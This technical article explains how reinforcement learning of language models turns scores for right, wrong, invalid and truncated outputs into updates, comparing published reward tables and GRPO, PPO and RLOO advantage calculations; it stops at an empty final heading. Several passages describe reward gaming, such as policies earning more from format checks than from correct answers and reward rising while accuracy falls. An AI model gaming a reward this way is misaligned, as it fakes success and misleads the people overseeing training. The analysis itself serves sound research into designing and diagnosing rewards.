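# Penalties for invalid and wrong outputs in reinforcement learning of language models

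## How an output becomes a score and a training update

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring what it did, and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after they have learned to predict text, especially for mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because training changes how likely it is to write each possible output for a given prompt.

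Whoever sets up the training must choose a score for each kind of output. This is easy for a right answer but harder when the model gives a wrong answer, leaves the answer out, declines to give one, or reaches the length limit before it finishes. Several calculations then turn each score into an update to the model, and they can enlarge, shrink or cancel the score's effect.

### One prompt through the loop

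Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the stored reference answer is 102. A template around the prompt specifies the response format, in this case some working followed by a last line that begins with "Answer:". The model writes several outputs for this prompt, which differ because it draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities. A program called the verifier then checks each output. Its first part, the parser, searches for the answer line and copies what follows "Answer:", and its second part compares the copy with 102. A reward table assigns a number to the result, and an update to the model's weights raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each output. The process then repeats with new prompts and the updated model.

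*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the model R1-Zero for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 outputs per question. A maths answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and a separate format reward was given for placing the reasoning between prescribed tags. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used no format reward. They drew 64 outputs for each of 128 prompts and gave 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 for everything else.

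The template around a question can greatly affect a model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.2% over five benchmarks on bare questions, but 0.0% with DeepSeek's template around the same questions. When a run starts near zero, the cause may therefore be the template rather than the model's mathematical ability.

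Five kinds of outcome recur throughout the subject. Here is one output of each kind for the sample prompt.

| Outcome | Sample output | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42. Answer: 102 | 102, which matches |
| Wrong answer | 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48. Answer: 108 | 108, which does not match |
| Invalid output | 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so it comes to 102. | No answer line |
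| Abstention | I can't work this out reliably. Answer: I don't know | A phrase that declines to answer |
| Truncated output | 10 × 6 = 60. To check, add 17 six times: 17, 34, 5 | Text that stops at the length limit |

The boundaries between these categories depend on the code. The invalid output above contains the correct product, and a more lenient parser would have found it. The program treats a truncated output as invalid unless it also checks whether the model ended the text itself. An abstention counts as a wrong answer unless the code has a rule for it. When the model operates a tool or plays a game, a command that the environment cannot execute counts as an invalid output, just as an unreadable answer does.

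Hu and colleagues score all of the last four rows 0, but other designers give them different scores. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, at first penalized truncated outputs by default. Its developers came to think this added noise, because sound reasoning could be penalized merely for being long.

### From score to update

The aim of training is to raise the average score over prompts q and outputs o. Write π(o | q) for the probability that the policy gives to an output and R for its score. The policy gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights, is then

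∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(o | q) ]

where J is the average score, E means an average over the policy's own outputs, and ∇ log π(o | q) is the direction that would make this particular output more likely. In words: sample an output, find the change of weights that would favour it, and move that way in proportion to its score. The simplest algorithm built on this formula has the name REINFORCE. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score multiplies every term. A pointless aside in a right answer gets the same push as the multiplication that made it right.

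With scores of 1 and 0, only the right output pushes at all. The other four become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one. Now suppose someone had written the table as 11 and 10. All five outputs would push upwards, the right one barely harder than the rest, and in any one batch the luck of the draw would swamp the difference. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every score:

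∇J = E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(o | q) ]

Subtracting b does not change the average direction of the update, provided that b does not depend on the output being scored. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, ∇ log π is zero, because no change of weights can make all outputs more likely at once, so b times that average is also zero. Subtracting b does change how much the estimate varies from batch to batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common mistake of treating a baseline as a penalty or an extra reward.

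The advantage is R − b, the reward minus the baseline. The update raises the probability of the output's tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. So if the baseline is above 0, the update discourages a wrong answer that scores 0, even if the reward table has no negative values.

### Three ways to compute the advantage

Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

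**A learned value function (PPO).** Proximal policy optimization trains a second network to predict, from the text so far, what score the output will end up with. Call its prediction before token t V(t). The algorithm first computes the surprise at each token, δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t), where r(t) is zero until the last token if the only reward is the final score. It then adds up the surprises from t onwards with shrinking weights:

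A(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

When γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and leave A(t) = R − V(t), the final score minus the prediction at that point, so each token has its own baseline. In the wrong answer above, suppose the value function predicts 0.2 at the start, 0.6 just before the model writes "48", and 0.05 afterwards. The opening tokens get −0.2, "48" gets −0.6, and the rest get −0.05. If the value function is accurate, the mistake gets the largest penalty.

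It is hard to make the value function accurate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that it is usually a model about as large as the policy, and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. Settings of λ below 1 rely more on its predictions, and they did worse in three separate experiments. Hu and colleagues saw training reward climb quickly to about 0.8 with λ = 1, but slowly and unsteadily with λ = 0.95. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did much worse than its own method on a maths benchmark with λ = 0.95, but nearly matched it with λ = 1. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) also found that higher λ did better, on a different kind of task scored by a model of human preferences.

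PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. Developers often make several updates from a single batch (16 in DeepSeek's case), so the policy has already shifted by the later ones. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, commonly 1.2 for increases and 0.8 for decreases, the objective stops pushing it further. For example, a token with a positive advantage that started at 1% gets no further push above 1.2% until the next batch.

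**The group mean (RLOO and Dr. GRPO).** The sampled outputs can serve as each other's baseline, so no second network is needed. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each output's score with the average score of the others in its group, which keeps the baseline independent of the output being judged. Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed, subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the output's own score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that the two differ only by a constant factor: with G outputs, RLOO's advantages are G/(G − 1) times as large, a difference of under 2% for a group of 64.

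**Group normalization.** Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If right outputs score 1, all others score 0, and a share p of the group is right, the result is √((1 − p)/p) for each right output and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each of the others (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026, *When Right Meets Wrong*). GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the probability ratio.

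For the five sample outputs, of which one is right, the mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. That gives:

| Calculation | Right output | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 1 | 0 |
| Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 1 | −0.25 |
| Group normalization (GRPO) | 2 | −0.5 |

Here every token of an output shares one advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the correct "10 × 6 = 60" in the wrong answer along with that of the "48". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO usually runs with many more samples per prompt than PPO, because an output's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with those of the other outputs for the same prompt.

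If all outputs to a prompt get the same score, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens when the model always succeeds, or when it always fails and every failure gets the same score. A reward table that scores invalid outputs differently from wrong answers can produce an update when every output fails, whereas a 1-or-0 table would produce none. However, that update may only favour readable wrong answers over invalid outputs.

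### The KL anchor

Many training runs also penalize the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old. The objective becomes the average score minus β times the KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues also write it as a corrected score for each output, R − β·log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the starting model. An output that has become ten times as likely then loses 2.3β. That would be 0.09 points at the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and 0.002 points at the β of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where right and wrong outputs differ by 1 point. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so drift was then measured from a more recent model.

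PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss and does not change the advantages. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that PPO's approach may implicitly penalize longer outputs, since they accumulate more of the KL penalty.

The KL penalty, which anchors the policy to its starting point, comes from training on human preferences, where another model estimates the score. That model is reliable only on text like its training data, and Ahmadian and colleagues describe the penalty as crucial there because the policy's writing loses coherence without it. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty because, they argue, a rule-based verifier removes the worry about reliability. Their argument holds only if the parser and the comparison stay accurate on whatever the policy comes to write. *DAPO* also drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning long reasoning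 has to move far from its starting point anyway. Hu and colleagues tested the question on a 7-billion-parameter model and got the best benchmark results with no KL penalty of either kind, which is decent evidence for their setting.

### What a learning curve shows

A learning curve plots some measure of the policy against the number of training steps. The measure is usually mean reward, the average score of the outputs sampled at each step. A curve that has stopped rising has reached a plateau.

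Mean reward is the sum of each outcome's share times its score, so very different mixtures of outcomes can give the same mean. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an invalid output −1. At the start, 30% of outputs are right, 30% are wrong and 40% are invalid, for a mean of −0.1. Several hundred steps later, every output is valid, 30% are right and 70% are wrong, for a mean of 0.3. Mean reward has risen by 0.4, but the model is right no more often than before. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed runs, reports a worse case, in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

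Accuracy therefore needs to be plotted separately, preferably on problems outside the training set. *DAPO* reports that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out ones.

The share of valid outputs needs to be tracked separately. It tends to change early and quickly. Hu and colleagues found that their base models soon followed the required layout even though no part of the reward was specifically for layout. A quick early rise in reward may therefore come mostly from an increase in valid outputs. A reward stuck at zero can mean that the model cannot do the task or that the parser cannot read the answers, and the valid share helps to tell the two apart. Because the parser may be the problem, Verma's checklist for a reward stuck at zero includes the answer extractor.

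Response length is the hardest of the four to interpret. In R1-Zero it grew steadily while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and DeepSeek interprets the growth as the model learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues offer a partly different explanation. The original GRPO formula divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens, so it penalizes each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token wrong answer. Wrong answers can therefore get longer without any improvement in reasoning. Training settings also affect length. Both length and accuracy in R1-Zero jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

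## How the reward table sets the ceiling and the trade-offs

Published reward tables use very different numbers, but some of the differences have no effect on which policy scores best. In *Cell-o1*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify the types of 8 to 15 cells at a time from their gene activity. An output scored 1 if every label was right, 0 if any label was wrong, and −1 if it broke the required format. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write programs. A program scored 1 if it passed all its unit tests (small automatic checks of its behaviour), −0.3 if it failed any of them, −0.6 if it crashed, and −1 if it did not compile. The lowest score is −1 in both tables, but the drop from a wrong output to that score, relative to the gain from wrong to right, is almost twice as large in *Cell-o1*.

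### Reducing a table to one number

Call the scores for right, wrong and invalid outputs R, W and I. Subtract W from all three and divide by R − W. A right answer now scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an invalid output −k, where

k = (W − I) / (R − W)

The penalty ratio k is the gap between the rewards for wrong and invalid outputs, divided by the gap between the rewards for right and wrong outputs. For the cell-labelling table, k is 1. The programming table has two kinds of invalid output, so it has two ratios, 0.3/1.3 = 0.23 for a crash and 0.7/1.3 = 0.54 for a program that does not compile.

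If a is the share of outputs that are right and i the share that are invalid, the mean reward on the new scale is

a·1 + (1 − a − i)·0 + i·(−k) = a − k·i

The conversion does not change which policy has the highest mean reward, and it changes little in training. Subtracting the baseline removes any constant added to every score. Dividing every score by the same number shrinks all the advantages equally, which has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, and GRPO's group normalization removes that effect too.

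The KL anchor is the exception, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the anchor's strength, β. For a single prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by e^((R − W)/β). If β is 0.25, a model that starts at 4% right ends at 69% with a gap of 1 between R and W, and at 99% with a gap of 2. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, which makes the factor about 70 billion with a gap of 1, so there the anchor affects how the model changes during training far more than it affects the final accuracy.

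### Where published tables fall

The 1-or-0 table of Hu and colleagues has a k of 0. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's account of its first reasoning model, gives 0 to a response that breaks the format, 0.1 to one that keeps it, and a further 0.9 if the answer is right. That makes k about 0.11. (Two smaller terms take off up to 0.1 near and beyond the length limit, and add 0.1 when problem, reasoning and answer share a language.)

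*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on logic puzzles with a reward that adds two scores. The format score is 1 if the format is correct and −1 if it is broken. The answer score is 2 for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, and −2 for one that is missing or unreadable. In the correct format, a right answer therefore totals 3 and a wrong one −0.5. The paper's description of how a broken format is scored can be read two ways. The total is −3 if the missing-answer score also applies, which gives a k of 0.71, or −1 if checking stops at the format, which gives a k of 0.14.

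For school maths problems, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists a reward of 2.0 for a correct answer and five smaller rewards, totalling 1.7, for things such as complete tags, a non-empty reasoning block and the presence of a number. A wrong answer can earn all 1.7. By contrast, *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) gives −10 to code that does not compile and between 0 and an adjustable maximum, λ, to code that does.

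| Reward table | Right | Wrong | Invalid | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Magistral* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Le and colleagues, crash | 1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.23 |
| Le and colleagues, no compilation | 1 | −0.3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −0.5 | −3 or −1 | 0.71 or 0.14 |
| *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, maths | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.85 |
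| Fang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, λ = 1 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

*DeepSeek-R1* weights its accuracy and format rewards equally. If the format reward is either 1 or 0, like the accuracy reward, then a correct answer in the required format scores 2, a wrong answer in that format scores 1, and an output that fails both checks scores 0, so k is again 1.

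Some reward tables also give programs partial credit. *MA-RLHF* (2024) keeps the two lower scores of *CodeRL* but replaces the rest with −0.3 plus 1.3 times the fraction of tests passed, which on the converted scale equals the fraction passed. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) gives 0.6 times the fraction passed, or 1 if the program passes every test. It has three negative scores: −0.5 for a compilation failure or timeout, −0.8 for most parsing failures, and −1 for prohibited edits or runtime violations. The formula a − k·i still works for such tables, but a stands for average credit instead of the share of outputs that are right.

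### What an invalid output costs

On the converted scale, turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 1 to the reward, and turning an invalid output into a wrong answer adds k. A change in behaviour that produces more invalid outputs therefore raises the average reward only if accuracy rises by more than k times the increase in the invalid rate.

Suppose a model starts to reason at greater length. Its accuracy rises from 45% to 48%, but it also reaches the length limit more often, so invalid outputs rise from 10% to 12%. The change in mean reward is 3 − 2k percentage points, so the longer reasoning raises the reward only if k is below 1.5. It gains one point when k is 1 but loses seven when k is 5, in which case training will tend to remove it.

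A large k can also make an answer that is certain to be wrong score higher than a method that is usually right. If a method yields an invalid output with probability q and is right every other time, its expected score is 1 − q − k·q. A readable but wrong answer scores 0, so the method scores higher only when q is below 1/(1 + k), which is 90% for a k of 0.11, 50% for a k of 1 and 9% for a k of 10. With the −10 table and λ at 1, a program that compiles and does nothing useful therefore outscores a method whose programs fail to compile one time in ten and are otherwise correct. This calculation shows which behaviour scores best, but only experiments that vary the penalty can show whether a given training run finds that behaviour.

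The arithmetic applies only when the policy caused the invalid output. If the machine that runs the tests failed instead, a penalty would teach the policy nothing. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* flags failures of the execution environment separately for some of its tasks.

### Additive and gated format rewards

Many designs check the answer and the layout separately. A lenient parser may find a right answer inside a broken layout, so designers have to decide what reward to give that output.

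An additive design scores correctness and formatting separately and adds the scores. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good formatting, so there are four possible totals. A gated design checks formatting first and scores correctness only if the response passes. In *Magistral*, a response fails if it lacks the reasoning tags, puts a maths answer outside a box, or puts code outside a code block. A response that fails gets 0 even if its answer is correct, which is less than a correctly formatted response gets for a wrong answer.

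*CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine, using a reward formula that looks like a compromise. The formula takes 0.2 from a right answer with broken structure. It gives 0.2 to a wrong answer with valid structure, and 0.1 to a wrong answer with broken structure that still has the answer tags.

| Output | Additive (Ding and colleagues) | Zhu and colleagues | Gated (*Magistral*) |
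|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right layout | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right answer, wrong layout | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right layout | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, wrong layout | 0 | 0.1 or 0 | 0 |

Apart from the 0.1 for answer tags, the rewards in the middle column are additive, with 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for valid structure. The formula subtracts 0.2 when a right answer has invalid structure and adds 0.2 when a wrong answer has valid structure, so valid structure is worth 0.2 either way.

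In an additive design where a correct answer earns 1 and the layout earns f, dropping the layout increases the expected reward only if it raises accuracy by more than f. That threshold is 10 percentage points for Ding and colleagues and 25 for Zhu and colleagues (0.2 divided by 0.8). It is 85 points in the maths table of *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, where the rewards that do not depend on correctness total 1.7 and a correct answer earns 2.0. A policy trained on that table could lose most of its accuracy and still earn more by satisfying the smaller checks. In the same paper's table for programming tasks, tags, syntax, non-empty reasoning and a measure of code complexity can earn 2.1, more than twice the 1.0 for passing the tests.

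Under a gate, a model can never increase its reward by abandoning the layout, even if doing so would make it more accurate. This suits tasks where another program has to read the answer, because a correct answer is useless if the program can't find it. A gate is much less suitable when the layout is cosmetic, because it rejects correct work over its appearance.

One system can contain both designs. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a response that leaves out the reasoning tags loses only the format reward. But the answer checker looks for maths answers in a specified place, such as a box, so even a correct answer elsewhere loses the accuracy reward. The later R1 model also received an additive reward for language, equal to the proportion of words in the target language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance, but accepted the trade-off because people prefer readable reasoning.

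Gates can cover more than format. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores a response as a weighted sum over several criteria, then multiplies the sum by two gates, each 0 or 1. The first is 0 if the response has violations such as repetition loops or mixed languages. The second is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so high scores on minor criteria cannot compensate. Verma recommends a gate on correctness once a model has learned to exploit a reward with several parts, so that secondary rewards, such as those for formatting, count only when the answer is right.

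### Reward ceilings

Suppose 80% of the prompts are solvable, the model has to answer every prompt, and its answers to the remaining 20% are always wrong. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the best possible policy has a mean reward of 0.8. If wrong answers score −1 instead, the same policy's mean reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A run that levels off at 0.6 may therefore have nothing left to learn under the second table, but under the first the model is still getting a quarter of the solvable prompts wrong.

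The same perfect policy would average 0.74 under the table of Le and colleagues, 0.82 under the main scores in *Magistral*, 2.3 under that of Xie and colleagues and 3.3 under the maths table of *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*. Converted, all of these are 0.8. The penalty ratio does not enter, because the best policy writes no invalid outputs as long as it can always write a readable wrong answer. (If the model may decline to answer, and the table scores this above a wrong answer, the ceiling is higher.)

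The prompts matter as much as the reward table, because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by luck. Guessing among four options on the unsolvable 20% adds 5 percentage points of accuracy. This raises the ceiling to 0.85 when right and wrong answers score 1 and 0, and to 0.70 when they score 1 and −1. Mistral rewrote its multiple-choice problems as ordinary ones, and Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice problems.

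Filtering the training problems also changes the ceiling. *Magistral* starts with 699,000 maths problems, of which 501,000 had a suitable format. Mistral sampled 16 solutions to each problem from an existing model, dropped the problems it never solved or solved too easily, and trained a new model on the rest. Mistral then used this stronger model to grade the whole original set again, so that problems too hard only for the weaker model could return. It also removed problems where most samples agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference, since the reference was probably wrong. This left 38,000 problems. Removing unsolvable problems and wrong references raises the ceiling towards 1, so two runs with identical reward tables can have different ceilings.

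Accuracy can plateau far below its ceiling. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem that it initially solved in 4% of attempts. Accuracy stalled at about 10% when the reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise, but reached 92% with partial credit for intermediate steps. The problem was solvable, so the ceiling for accuracy was 100% in both runs. The first run stalled because the model produced too few right answers to learn from. One problem in an idealized setting is a narrow test, but it is enough to show that the ceiling can't be inferred from a plateau.

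### Splitting a reward curve

If a policy's outputs are 45% right, 45% wrong and 10% invalid, half of its valid answers are right. If it then learns to make every output valid but gets no better at the task, its outputs will be 50% right and 50% wrong.

| Penalty ratio | Mean reward before | Mean reward after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| k = 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
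| k = 5 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The model has learned the same thing in all three rows, but the curve rises eleven times as much with k = 5 as with k = 0.

The change in reward equals the change in accuracy minus k times the change in the invalid share. In the last row, the gain in accuracy contributes 0.05 and the drop in the invalid share contributes 0.50. The 0.05 also comes from formatting, since the newly readable outputs are right as often as the other valid ones. To separate skill from formatting, one can plot accuracy among valid outputs, a/(1 − i), which stays at 0.50 throughout. However, this measure can fall even when the model has lost no skill. If the invalid outputs were mostly attempts at the hardest problems, making them readable adds mostly wrong answers.

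Fang and colleagues report accuracy and format validity on their test set, so we can calculate the effect of k for real models. The first two rows below show general-purpose models that were not trained on the task. The third shows a model fine-tuned on examples to give labels without reasoning, and o1 is an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Model | Right | Invalid | Reward, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 |
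|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 96.1% | 0 | −0.96 | −4.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 5.8% | 0 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 29.7% | 9.2% | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| o1 | 19.0% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final model of Fang and colleagues | 32.9% | 1.7% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The first two models never label a whole batch correctly, yet when k is 1 their rewards differ by 0.90, nearly three times the distance from 0 to the final model's score. Changing k can also change how the models rank. The fine-tuned Llama beats o1 on accuracy by almost 11 points, but when k is above about 1.16, the penalty for Llama's invalid outputs outweighs that lead.

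Partial credit can change how a reward curve looks in the same way a penalty can. In one run, Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the right answer to the competition problem. When they then gave credit for intermediate steps, the model's mean reward climbed to about 0.6, while its rate of right answers stayed at zero.

### Comparing runs with different tables

Converting both tables to 1, 0 and −k puts two runs on a common scale, but k·i is still mixed into the result. If the runs also report the share of invalid outputs, accuracy follows directly:

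a = (mean reward − W)/(R − W) + k·i

For example, suppose the mean reward is 1.25 under Xie and colleagues' table, which gives a broken format −3, and 10% of outputs are invalid. The converted reward is (1.25 + 0.5)/3.5 = 0.50, and adding 0.71 × 0.10 gives an accuracy of 57%.

If the share of invalid outputs is unknown, the mean reward gives only a range for accuracy. Let r be the converted mean reward. Accuracy is at least r (or zero, if r is negative) and at most (r + k)/(1 + k), its value if every output that isn't right is invalid. For the example policy before it learned the format, the reward of 0.45 at k = 0 fixes accuracy at 45%. The reward of 0.35 at k = 1 allows anything from 35% to 67.5%, and the reward of −0.05 at k = 5 allows anything from 0% to 82.5%. A heavy penalty therefore makes the reward curve almost useless as a measure of accuracy.

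When a reward gives partial credit, its average can't be converted into the share of outputs that are fully right. Fang and colleagues tried a reward that averaged the share of cells labelled correctly with the all-or-nothing score. Training reward was higher than in their main run, but test performance was about the same and slightly less stable. Part of the increase in reward comes from the scoring rule itself. The final model labels 68.5% of cells and 32.9% of whole batches correctly, so the same outputs would average 0.51 under the blended reward and 0.33 under the strict one, before any penalty for format.

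It is safer to compare the two models by their counts of right, wrong and invalid outputs than by their training rewards. The counts come from running saved copies of both models on the same held-out prompts, with the same template and length limit, and classifying the outputs with one parser. They are enough to calculate what either model would score under any reward table that depends only on those three outcomes.

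## How the advantage calculation changes a penalty

The reward table determines which policy scores best, but the model learns from advantages, and calculating them can strengthen, weaken or cancel a penalty. GRPO's group normalization has the largest effect because it subtracts the mean of the group's rewards and also divides by their standard deviation.

### Changes to the table that have no effect

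Let r be an output's reward, m the mean reward of its group and s the standard deviation. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number α and then adds β. The mean becomes αm + β, so the output's distance from the mean becomes α(r − m). The standard deviation becomes αs. The new advantage is

α(r − m) / (αs) = (r − m) / s

which is the same as the old one. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, a paper on models that zoom into large photographs, prove this. They also show that the squared advantages average exactly 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal.

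A table of +1 for right and −1 for wrong is the 1-or-0 table multiplied by 2 and lowered by 1. The two tables therefore give identical updates when no other outcome occurs. A group with three right and five wrong answers gets advantages of +1.29 and −0.77 under both, although its mean reward is 0.375 under one table and −0.25 under the other. Scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 does not discourage it any more strongly. Nor does it weaken the KL anchor, which GRPO keeps separate from the advantages. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails for rewards that differ by about as little as that constant.)

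The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. If a group has six wrong answers and two invalid outputs, each wrong answer gets +0.58 and each invalid output gets −1.73, whether k is 0.11 or 10. If k is 0, all eight advantages are zero. So on a prompt that the model never solves, the designer can turn the penalty on or off but can't adjust its size. A penalty meant to make a model decline rather than guess can lose its intended size in the same way.

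The size of k affects an update only through groups that contain right, wrong and invalid outputs. If a policy's outputs are 45% right, 45% wrong and 10% invalid on every prompt, about 56% of its groups of eight will contain all three. If the invalid share falls to 2%, with the rest split evenly between right and wrong, about 15% will.

### A group with all three outcomes

A group of eight outputs might contain three right answers, three wrong answers and two invalid outputs. If these receive rewards of 1, 0 and −k respectively, the mean reward is (3 − 2k)/8 and the standard deviation is √(12k² + 12k + 15)/8. When k is 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.78, so a right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.78 = 1.12.

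| Penalty ratio | Right | Wrong | Invalid | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
| k = 1 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 | 1.28 |
| k = 1.5 | +1.03 | 0 | −1.55 | 1.03 |
| k = 5 | +0.77 | +0.36 | −1.70 | 0.41 |
| k without limit | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |

Raising k from 1 to 5 makes the advantage of an invalid output only 18% more negative, but it shrinks the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers by two thirds. A larger penalty raises the group's standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks every other difference in the group. In the limit of large k, the update only separates valid outputs from invalid ones.

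Wrong answers get a positive advantage when the group's mean reward is below zero, which happens when k exceeds the number of right answers divided by the number of invalid outputs, here 3/2 = 1.5. The number of wrong answers doesn't affect this threshold. The threshold is lower on harder prompts. With one right answer and two invalid outputs it is 0.5, and with no right answers any positive k is enough.

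This follows from the reward table and is not a fault in the algorithm, since a wrong answer scores above this group's average. The effect fades as invalid outputs become rarer, but while it lasts, the update makes particular wrong answers more likely, and later updates may have to undo that.

All eight outputs share one mean and one standard deviation, so changing a single score changes every advantage. Suppose the penalty k is 5 and an improved parser reads one of the two invalid outputs as a wrong answer. The advantage of the remaining invalid output falls from −1.70 to −2.56, and the advantage of each right answer falls from 0.77 to 0.67. If k were 0, the advantages would stay the same, because invalid outputs and wrong answers would have the same score. When an agent's outputs from several steps of a task are pooled in one group, a penalty at one step can also change the advantages at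 other steps.

*SetGRPO* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this coupling with a language model as the grader. The model scored the same groups of outputs twice, and the differences in advantage between the two scorings were correlated across each group. In some cases, the two scorings produced updates that pointed in partly opposite directions. A rule-based parser gives the same score every time, but its mistakes also affect advantages across the group.

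### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, right answers in the eight-output group with k at 5 get an advantage of +1.88, wrong answers +0.88 and invalid outputs −4.13. The gap between right and wrong answers is 1 for every k. As in GRPO, wrong answers get a positive advantage once k exceeds 1.5, because dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the advantage's sign.

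For a single prompt, the two methods give advantages in the same proportions, so they push the model in the same direction. They differ in how much the prompt counts compared with the rest of the batch. Suppose the batch also contains a prompt with four right and four wrong answers. Without the division, these answers get advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, and the prompt with the invalid outputs contributes about half of the batch's total squared advantage when k is 0 and 96% when k is 5.

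Common optimizers such as Adam adjust the step to the recent size of the gradients, so the model learns less from the other prompt. GRPO gives both prompts equal weight whatever k is. A large penalty therefore shrinks the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers to the same prompt when the method includes the division, and reduces how much the model learns from other prompts when it doesn't.

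The size of a reward difference can also carry useful information. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*) wanted to shorten answers to easy questions while leaving long answers to hard ones mostly alone. They gave each right answer a reward of 1 + α/√(length) and used a leave-one-out baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. If α is 1, an answer of 300 tokens earns 0.017 more than one of 600 tokens, while an answer of 7,000 tokens earns only 0.002 more than one of 10,000. Group normalization would remove this contrast whenever all answers to a prompt are right, because it rescales both differences to the same scale.

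On AIME 2024, the paper's 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.7% with an average of 9,056 tokens. An earlier method that standardizes lengths within each prompt reached 48.7% with an average of 9,721 tokens. The two length penalties also have different shapes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of standardizing.

### Small penalties that become large

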